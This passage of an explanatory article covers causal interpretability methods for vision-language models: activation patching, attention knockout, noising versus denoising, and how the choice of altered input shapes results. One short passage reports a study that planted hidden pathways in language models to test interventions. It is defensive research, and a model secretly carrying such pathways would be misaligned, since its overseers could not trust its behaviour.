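# Input interventions in the causal interpretability of vision-language models

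## Vision-language models and the three-run patching experiment

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text and produces text or, in some cases, only a score. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", it might answer "red". The model computes that answer with billions of learned numbers across dozens of layers, and the answer alone does not show which parts of the computation mattered. Researchers in causal interpretability try to find out by experiment. They change the image or the question on purpose (an input intervention), run the model on both the original and the changed input, and copy internal states from one run into the other to learn which states carry the difference. They developed this method on text-only models, and much of the difficulty of using it on images comes from that.

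### From pixels to the first word of the answer

A typical VLM joins three networks. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small connecting network converts those vectors into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model produces the answer one piece of text at a time. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model used in many of the earlier experiments, has a particularly simple version of this design. Its encoder, CLIP, cuts a 336 by 336 pixel image into square patches and, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), outputs a 24 by 24 grid of patch vectors, 576 in all. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, in which the connecting network, called the projector, was a single learned matrix that mapped each patch vector to a vector of the size the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5 replaced this matrix with a two-layer network.

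Each converted vector is called a visual token. The visual tokens come before the question's tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model processes both in the same way. Each visual token corresponds to one area of the picture, but it can carry information from other areas because the encoder combines information across patches before passing its output to the projector.

Newer models handle images in more complicated ways. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token and accepts images of many sizes, so the number of visual tokens varies. The image also enters the language model more than once, through a design called DeepStack. Features from three intermediate levels of the encoder pass through their own connecting networks, and the model adds the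 results to the states of the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model.

Meta's Llama 3 instead adds a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Text positions receive the image encoder's output directly through these added layers, so the text sequence contains no visual tokens. A researcher who wants to change the image's contribution has to do so in the encoder or at the cross-attention layers.

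Inside the language model every position in the sequence has a state, a vector that each layer updates by addition:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the state of position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it may read from and outputs a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP processes one position at a time. Since layers only add to the state, researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

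In ordinary language models of this type, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The image comes before the question in the LLaVA set-up, so the question tokens can use information from the visual tokens, but the states at the visual positions are the same whatever the user asks. The final input token can use information from every position. From that token's state after the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the first word of the answer.

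### Information that is present and information that matters

One way to study these states is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. In its simplest form, $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, the probe takes a state $h$ and predicts some property of the input, such as the position of a dot in a chart. If it succeeds on new examples, the state contains that information in an easily readable form, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

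*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) asked three VLMs questions about simple scatter plots and trained probes on the models' internal states. Even when a model gave the wrong coordinates for a data point, probes could recover the correct ones from its vision encoder. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the information reaches the model's answer. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a property is missing, since it rules out only a linear encoding.

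Attention maps, which show a head's weights as a heat map over the image, can lead people to the same inference. A high weight means that the head took much of its input from that area, but it doesn't show whether that input changed the answer. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) cites a line of work against equating attention with explanation.

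Testing whether a model uses information requires changing its internal states and observing the effect on its answer. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) first located the image positions where probes could read properties of a diagram, then replaced the states there with an average over the whole dataset and measured the loss of accuracy. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) instead swapped states between inputs. The layers where a probe could decode a visual judgement did not always match those where a swap changed the answer, so the place where information can be decoded may not be where the model uses it.

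### Causal mediation

The reasoning behind such swaps comes from the statistical analysis of medical trials. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug then affects health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In causal mediation terms, the drug is the treatment, the aspirin is the mediator, and the patient's health is the outcome.

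*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this scheme to language models. The treatment was an edit to a sentence, the mediators were neurons and attention heads, and the outcome was a measure of gender bias. After the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2, the main model studied, gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

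The indirect effect was the change in the model's output when the prompt kept the word "nurse" but one component was set to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". That change must have passed through the component. The direct effect was the change in output when the word was edited to "man" but the component was held at its value for "nurse".

This analysis suits neural networks better than patients, because a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence under many different treatments but can't observe how the same patient would have responded to a different drug. In the small version of GPT-2, on sentences that test how a model resolves pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, which suggests that the mechanism is compact. The bias came from training. On a set of sentences about professions, the total effect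 averaged 112 in the trained model and 0.12 in a copy with random weights.

Two years later Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model keeps facts. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They did not swap the subject for another one. They added random noise to the vectors of the words "Space Needle", with a spread three times that of the model's word vectors, so that the model mostly lost track of what the sentence was about. Then they ran the damaged sentence again and restored a single internal state to its original value. Both effects are simple differences in the probability $P$ of the right answer $o$:

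$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss. The importance of this early site at the subject was a new finding, while the importance of the states just before the output was expected. MLP blocks contributed most at the early site, where restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

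Later work has only partly confirmed these findings. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the noise experiment on several model families. GPT and LLaMA models behaved as Meng's group had found, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more than the MLPs. A second test on the Qwen models removed attention's contribution from the restored run. This hardly reduced the effect, which seemed to contradict the first test. A third test, which set the outputs of whole blocks to zero, again supported the first. Since many current VLMs contain a Qwen language model, the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to how they behave, though the Qwen model that Choe's group reported on in most detail had only 1.5 billion parameters and predates the one in Qwen3-VL.

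Vig's group copied states from the altered run into the original one. This is now called noising, and it tests whether a state is necessary for the answer. Meng's group copied states from the original run into the altered one, which is now called denoising and tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer. Researchers disagree about whether noise is a fair way to damage an input. Palit and colleagues extended the noise method to BLIP, a VLM, in 2023, but in early 2025 Lin and colleagues still found few applications of causal tracing to multimodal models.

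### The three runs

The general procedure has several names, including activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against "causal tracing" because some people use it only for the version with noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of one model. Suppose we have a VLM, a photograph of a red bus, a copy in which the bus is blue, and the question "What colour is the bus?" The three runs are then as follows.

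1. In the clean run the model processes the original photograph, and the researcher stores its internal states, at every layer and position of interest.
2. In the corrupted run the model processes the blue bus with the same question, and the researcher records the scores for "red" and "blue".
3. In the patched run the model processes the blue bus again. At one chosen place the researcher overwrites the state with the stored one from the clean run. Everything downstream of that place then follows from the mixture, and the researcher reads off the scores once more.

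If the answer moves from "blue" towards "red", the patched state carried information about the bus's colour that later layers used. The third run has to be repeated for each layer and position tested, and the results are usually charted with layers on one axis and positions on the other.

The edges of such a chart are uninformative. Patching all the visual tokens where a LLaVA-type model first receives them amounts to swapping the photograph, so it must restore the answer in full. Patching the final token after the last layer must do the same, since the model computes the answer only from that state. The informative region is in between, where the decisive information moves from the visual positions to the final one.

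Patches can be coarse or fine. Patching a position's whole residual stream replaces everything accumulated there up to that layer, while patching the output of one head or one MLP block replaces only that component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches and narrowing down. This is almost necessary with images, because the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens and 32 layers, so patching each token separately at each layer takes 18,432 runs for a single pair of photographs.

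### Measuring a patch

Let $r$ be the answer that the clean input calls for ("red") and $r'$ the answer that the corrupted one calls for ("blue"). The logit difference is

$$LD = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r')$$

and a patch's effect is the amount by which it moves this number. Dividing by the full gap between the two unpatched runs gives the normalised recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

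A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. In mediation terms, recovery is the indirect effect as a share of the total effect. If the patch instead goes from the corrupted run into the clean one, this share is $(LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}})/(LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}})$. As an alternative, Meng's group used the raw change in probability, $P_{\text{patched}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)$.

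An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. Patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost to corruption, a recovery of 0.5. If "red" and "blue" are the only answers with non-negligible probability, the same runs can also be scored by the probability of "red" or by whether "red" is the top answer.

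| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "red" | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| "Red" is the top answer | yes | no | yes | 1 |

So the same patch restores half, seven tenths or all of the behaviour, depending on the measure. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each component adds to the residual stream, which shifts the logits by a roughly constant amount, but the same shift can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A yes-or-no measure is even coarser and can make one component look responsible for the whole effect because it happened to push the answer past the threshold.

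The logit difference can rise even when a patch carries no information about red. If a patch damages the model so that it no longer favors either "red" or "blue", the difference goes from −2 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also looking at the two answers' scores separately. The recovery ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, because its denominator is then close to zero. Experimenters commonly keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, which reduces this instability but leaves the model's failures unexamined.

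VLM studies also use other measures. Tartaglini and colleagues report a success rate, the share of image pairs in which the patch changed the model's answer to the correct one for the other image. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead averages the probability of that answer. When no particular pair of answers is of interest, the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the model's entire output distribution with that of the clean run.

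### Attention knockout

Patching picks out states. A companion method, attention knockout, tests the connections between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it for text. Before a head's weights go through softmax, the model adds a mask $M$ that is minus infinity wherever a position would read a later one, which makes the weight there zero. Knockout extends the mask. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in layer $\ell$, the researcher sets

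$$M_{rc}^{(\ell)} = -\infty$$

for every head in that layer, and generally does so over a window of neighbouring layers at once. No second input is needed. The usual measure is the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer, $100 \times (p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, with $p_1$ the probability before the block and $p_2$ the probability after it.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used knockout to trace image information through LLaVA models. They tested six types of question about photographs and applied the knockout to windows of nine layers. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, keeping the question tokens from reading the visual tokens in the lowest layers cut the answer's probability by about 60% on average, and a second, smaller drop appeared around layer 10. Keeping the final token from reading the question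 tokens in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30% on one type of question. Keeping the final token from reading the visual tokens had almost no effect on most question types, so the image information evidently reached the answer through the question tokens.

That last result also shows a limitation of knockout, which blocks only direct connections in the chosen layers. Information that has already moved to a third position can still travel on from there. A reader who knew only that the final token did not need direct access to the visual tokens might wrongly conclude that the image hardly mattered. *From Vision to Language* (2026) applies knockout to models that answer questions about video, blocking the text tokens from attending to the visual ones.

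### What is harder with images

In text, researchers can often alter the input by replacing one word or name. Changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" changes the expected answer from "Paris" to "Rome", while the rest of the sentence stays the same. Zhang and Nanda require the replacement to be similar in meaning to the original and to have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run matches one in the other. Images have no vocabulary that could supply such a replacement. Researchers can add noise to an image, cover part of it, replace it with another photograph or repaint a single object, but each method also changes different things besides the one they want to study.

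Visual information is also spread across many tokens. A landmark's name takes up only a few, while a bus in a photograph may cover dozens, and information about it reaches tokens outside that area. Tartaglini and colleagues measured this spread in the vision encoders of their three models, using pairs of scatter plots with minimal differences. At the first layer, swapping only the tokens that contained the data points changed the answer every time. Deeper in the encoder, swapping those tokens had less and less effect, and swapping a whole layer had more effect than swapping either the data points or the background alone. An object may therefore have determined the answer even if patching its tokens in a deep layer does little, because tokens elsewhere in the image can carry copies of its information.

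Finally, the two images must have token grids of the same shape. Tartaglini's group replaced each vector with the one from the same row and column of the other image, which works only if the other image has that row and column. LLaVA-1.5 guarantees this by converting every image into the same grid of 576 tokens. In the Qwen series, the number of tokens depends on the image's size. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. The grids of two photographs of different sizes usually don't match, and even equal token counts don't guarantee a match, since a wide image and a tall one can have the same number of tokens in differently shaped grids. The usual solution is to put both images on canvases of the same size. Control experiments have the same constraint. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) also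 patched in states from an unrelated clean input as a comparison, and that input had to have the same alignment as the one under study.

In DeepStack designs, image features enter the language model at its input and again over the next few layers. Overwriting the visual tokens at the input therefore leaves the later layers still adding features of the image being replaced, even when the two images have matching grids. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, measured this effect by supplying different versions of one photograph at the different entry points, with an object recoloured from red to blue in only one version. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object at the input alone changed 65 to 74% of the answers about it, while recolouring it at the later entry points alone changed none. In the original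 DeepStack model, recolouring at the input changed 5% and recolouring at the later entry points changed 63%. A patch at the input layer would thus nearly exchange the object's colour in Qwen3-VL but have little effect on it in the original DeepStack model.

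## Why the choice of altered input decides what patching can find

If a state is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, patching it changes nothing, even if the model relies on it heavily. Patching can therefore detect a component only if the altered input changes the component's output.

Let $M(x)$ be the state of component $M$ when the model processes input $x$, and let $x'$ be the altered input. Patching $M$ can change the answer only if $M(x) \neq M(x')$. The model computes all its states from its input, so for a given $x$, the choice of $x'$ determines which components can show an effect. Two researchers who alter the same photograph differently are asking different questions, so they may get different results without either making a mistake.

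Patching in a different state doesn't guarantee an effect, since later layers may not use the difference. When patching does have an effect, the component carries some part of the difference between the two inputs, and the answer depends on that part. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because the component may play no role in the task or may perform the same essential computation in both runs.

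Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which can locate components that deal with who the person is. It can't locate the components that work out that the next word is a country, because both prompts require this and the change of name makes no difference to those components. Researchers can study different features of the same prompt by changing what they pair it with. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark.

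The dependence on the altered input is explicit in the indirect effect, the usual measure of a component's importance, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write for noising as

$$S(M, x, x') = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

Here $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the model's score on input $x$ when $M$ has the state it takes on $x'$. Because the definition includes $x'$, a component's importance score is always relative to a pair of inputs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, therefore used two kinds of altered prompt, one that changed the symbol labeling the correct option and one that changed the option's content.

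### One sentence altered in five ways

In a much-studied task called indirect object identification, GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The model has to detect that "John" occurs twice and output the other name. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the three names, and each traces a different property.

| Change | Names in order | What patching can trace |
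|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary, John | |
| Use new names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| Repeat the other name | John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Swap the names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Remove the repetition | John, Mary, Alice | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
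| Use three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

Swapping the names throughout changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", but the answer is still the second name in the sentence. A component that records only "the second name is the answer" has the same state in both runs, so patching can't reveal it. If the altered sentence instead repeats the other name, the answer becomes the first name, and patching can reveal the component.

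Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small input changes for exploration, which help narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm that a proposed circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) is complete, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### A red car and four altered images

The same reasoning applies to images. Suppose a LLaVA-style VLM receives a photograph of a red car with the question "Is the car red?" and answers "yes". A researcher could use any of four altered images for the corrupted run.

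| Altered image | Information that differs | What patching could find | What it would miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | Almost everything about the picture | Places through which image information reaches the answer | Colour can't be told apart from the car's presence, and some effects may be reactions to the noise itself |
| Plain grey image | The car's presence, position and colour, and the scene | Much the same places | "Red" can't be told apart from "there is a car" |
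| Photograph of another car, a blue one | Colour, model, position and background | States that carry whatever separates the two photographs and affects the answer | Recognising that there is a car, which happens in both runs; colour and position are mixed together |
| The same car recoloured blue | Colour, and whatever the encoder derives from it | Where the colour information is and how it reaches the final token | How the model finds the car, which is in the same place in both images |

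When the altered input shows a different car, the choice of measure removes some of the confusion. The make of the car differs between the photographs, but restoring it should not change the score for "yes" against "no". The car's position can still affect the score, because the model needs it to pick out the right colour. A patch that restores only the colour may fail when the rest of the network still represents a car on the other side of the picture.

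With the recoloured car, a head that reads from the car's area has nearly the same attention weights in both runs, but its output encodes a different colour. Patching the output could therefore change the answer even though patching the weights would do almost nothing. A researcher who tested only the weights might conclude that the head was irrelevant.

Noise and the grey image also don't imply a particular wrong answer. The model might say "no" because it detects no red car, or "yes" because it tends to agree when the image is uninformative. In the second case, the outputs of the two runs hardly differ, so there is little difference for a patch to remove.

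The question is the same for all four images, so patching with them cannot show where the model stores the colour named in the question. To find that, the researcher would keep the photograph and change the question to "Is the car blue?" The correct answer again changes from "yes" to "no", but the changed information is now in the text.

Patching has little to find if an alteration hardly changes the tokens. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) compared four kinds of corruption in two VLMs: adding noise to the visual tokens, dropping them, shuffling them, and blurring the image. Blur produced an early peak in one model but not in the other, whose image tokenizer (the network that converts the picture into tokens) is robust to blur.

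Conversely, alterations that remove the same information can give similar results. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the image with random pixels, a black image or a white one, and then restored the states at the text positions in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. The model then answered 94.9%, 95.1% and 94.7% of questions about relations between objects correctly. Results on recognition questions were less consistent, at 81.9% with random pixels and 91.7% with either plain image. The patch restored all the text states at once, so the agreement doesn't show that the three alterations would single out the same individual heads.

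### Denoising and noising

The direction of the patch matters as well as the pair of inputs, because denoising (clean into corrupted) and noising (corrupted into clean) can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two small circuits in which components A and B feed into C, and only C directly affects the output.

In an AND circuit, C is active only if A and B both are. Restoring only one of them in the corrupted run has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in the clean run switches C off. In an OR circuit, either A or B is enough to activate C. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run switches C back on, while corrupting one in the clean run has no effect because the other still works.

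| Circuit | Components that denoising finds | Components that noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C |

AND structures occur where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures occur where a model has backup routes, as some VLMs do. In an OR structure, an experimenter who uses only noising may dismiss an important head because another can replace it.

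The altered input also affects which parts of a circuit patching reveals. Suppose the model needs both the car's position and the colour at that position to answer the question about the red car. If the corrupted image shows a blue car somewhere else, both differ, and denoising either alone doesn't restore the answer. If it shows the same car recoloured in the same place, the position is already right in the corrupted run, so denoising the colour alone restores the answer. The second experiment therefore doesn't show that the position is needed, even though the circuit is the same in both.

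Heimersheim and Nanda caution that restoring a late component's clean state can be enough to recover the answer even when earlier components contributed to it. In an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean state already contains the results of everything that came before it.

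Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the gap between the two directions as a formula. With $x$ as the clean input and $x'$ as the corrupted one,

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$$

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$$

$$\text{interaction} = \text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect}$$

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. If the score is 1 when C is active and 0 otherwise, patching A in the AND circuit gives a denoising effect of 0 and a noising effect of 1, so the interaction is +1. In the OR circuit, the denoising effect is 1 and the noising effect is 0, so the interaction is −1. The interaction is zero when the component's contribution adds to the other components' contributions.

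They also prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the altered input moves the component's output, how far it moves the signals that bypass the component, and how strongly the later computation curves between the runs. When the two inputs are very similar, the first two quantities are small, so noising and denoising should agree.

Their measurements on GPT-2 small fit this. They ranked all attention heads by each method and computed the correlation between the two rankings. For subject–verb agreement, where the altered prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the two names were swapped but only 0.509 when unrelated names replaced all the names. In GPT-2 medium, this last figure fell to 0.15. Changing how the prompt was altered was thus enough to make two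 methods that had ranked the heads almost identically produce very different rankings.

A study of code found a similar pattern for close pairs in more recent models. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a small change to either the description or the code, such as "odd" for "even", made the two conflict. They patched in both directions in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The median best recovery was about 1 at the changed words (peaking around layer 2), 0.52 at a few intermediate tokens (around layers 10 and 11), and about 1 at the final token (in layers 23 to 26). The sequence was similar in both directions and for both kinds of change. Because these patches replaced the whole residual stream at a position, they could not reveal disagreements over single heads.

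Noising and denoising each miss something, so Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined them in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They prove that noising recovers complete AND gates, that denoising recovers complete OR gates, and that both recover what they call ADDER gates, where contributions add up. A connection therefore belongs to an AND gate if it appears only under noising, an OR gate if it appears only under denoising, and an ADDER gate if it appears under both.

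To check this classification in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. In OR gates, removing one did little damage, and in ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect if the heads back each other up. The sorting works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size, since otherwise some ADDER connections end up in the wrong class.

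Patching in both directions shows only that a component's effect depends on the rest of the model, not which other component is responsible. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one place at a time can't in general determine whether one head's effect depends on another head, and adds interventions that test this directly.

### Noise compared with word replacement

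The most influential comparison of altered inputs is Zhang and Nanda's study of text models. They compared adding noise, as Meng's group did, with swapping the key word for a similar one, which they call symmetric token replacement.

To study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they built 145 pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly near layer 16, in line with the original finding, but with replacement the peak was barely noticeable. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise than under replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference.

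Part of the peak came from patching several layers together. Restoring one MLP layer at a time gave no strong peak in the middle layers with either method. The evidence that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in a narrow band of layers thus depends on both the choice of noise and the number of layers patched together.

They then turned to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had already mapped a circuit of attention heads. They patched one head at a time on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the logit difference as the measure, they found the following heads. (The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

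| Words altered | Method | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Replacement | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

On this measure, switching between noise and replacement changed the result by at most one head, while altering different words changed most of the helpful heads that patching found. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the "name movers", which copy the answer to the output. Patching missed two of them when the second "John" was altered. When the other two names were altered, it found all three but missed the earlier heads, which detect the repetition and steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

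The methods differed more on other measures. With probability as the measure, noise missed heads 8.10 and 9.9, which replacement found. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, though that head normally helps with the task by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. Under noise, its attention pattern largely disappeared, probably because a head in layer 0 receives the noisy word vectors directly.

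Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model out of distribution, meaning that its internal states are unlike those in training, so some of its mechanisms stop working normally. Their evidence was the attention of the name mover heads, which on clean prompts averaged 0.58 on the correct name. After replacement, the heads behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles swapped. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

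Divided attention alone is weak evidence, since a mechanism that works normally might also divide its attention when it lacks information about which name occurs twice. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the outputs of the heads that normally steer the name movers, which should supply the missing information. After replacement, this recovered the full logit difference (a recovery of 1.04), but under noise the recovery was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. The noise had evidently disturbed something besides the information that these heads supply. The study calls its evidence for the out-of-distribution explanation tentative.

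On a third task, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacement found five heads by logit difference. Four of them had either appeared in earlier research that used more elaborate methods or also appeared under other measures. Noise found only three of the five, along with five others, and its charts showed no clear pattern.

Later papers on VLMs have sometimes overstated these findings. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, which introduced an image version of token replacement, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) write that Zhang and Nanda "demonstrate" that noise can lead to "illusory" patching results. Zhang and Nanda raise this possibility in their recommendations, but they don't present an example of it, and they say that they do not claim the results from noise are "illusory or overly inflated".

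Noise does not always give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic, patching single MLP layers at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times more concentrated with replacement than with noise, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same concentration. This suggests that noise does not simply inflate peaks.

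They recommend replacement whenever it is possible and allow noise where no suitable replacement exists. Images often have no suitable replacement, and noise is still used. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added noise to all visual tokens in four VLM families, using enough to reduce accuracy to chance. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng's group used, so the noise level needs to be chosen carefully.

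Finding different circuits with two altered inputs doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits that detect repeated sequences in ESM-3, a model trained on proteins, using several kinds of altered sequence. The circuits differed in size, but those found with one kind of alteration worked about as well when tested with another. In GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters, Méloux and colleagues found that circuits changed considerably under almost every variation they tried, including resampling the data. Some of the difference between circuits found with two alterations may therefore come from sampling, which researchers can estimate by repeating the search with the same alteration on new samples.

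### The out-of-distribution objection

Replacing a word or changing a car's color in the image gives the model an ordinary input, which avoids the most obvious problem with noise. However, the patched run still mixes activations from two inputs. If a researcher copies ten visual tokens from one photograph into another, each token comes from a real image, but there may be no image that would produce the combination.

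Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this happens widely. In their simplest proof, they suppose that all natural states of some kind lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point as far as $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. They also measured such departures in trained networks for three common techniques that alter or reconstruct internal states.

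A departure from the activations that natural inputs produce is called harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. The patched model may then give the expected answer through that pathway, and the researcher would mistake this for evidence of how the model normally works. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim being tested, because one that doesn't change the answer can still invalidate a claim about an individual layer.

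Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how to recognise the pernicious cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

On a pronoun task, two standard measures of how far a patched state is from natural states did worse than chance in every model at separating misleading successes from genuine ones. This is because the misleading interventions tended to produce states closer to natural ones. A patched state's closeness to natural states therefore does not guarantee that the model reached its answer in the ordinary way.

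A more successful test kept each unit in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one experiment on subject–verb agreement. That experiment used an optimised search that excluded the part of the state that normally carries the information, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary patching. The test is unreliable for pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

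## Adding noise to an image or masking parts of it

A researcher can create a corrupted run without a second photograph by adding noise to the image, replacing it with a blank one or covering part of it. Patching then shows which states from the clean run restore the original answer. Results from two early experiments seem to conflict on where those states are. Adding noise to BLIP's input in 2023 suggested that they were in the last layers of the network, while a related method used on LLaVA in 2024 suggested the first few. The experiments altered different parts of the input, which explains at least some of the disagreement.

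### Where the alteration enters

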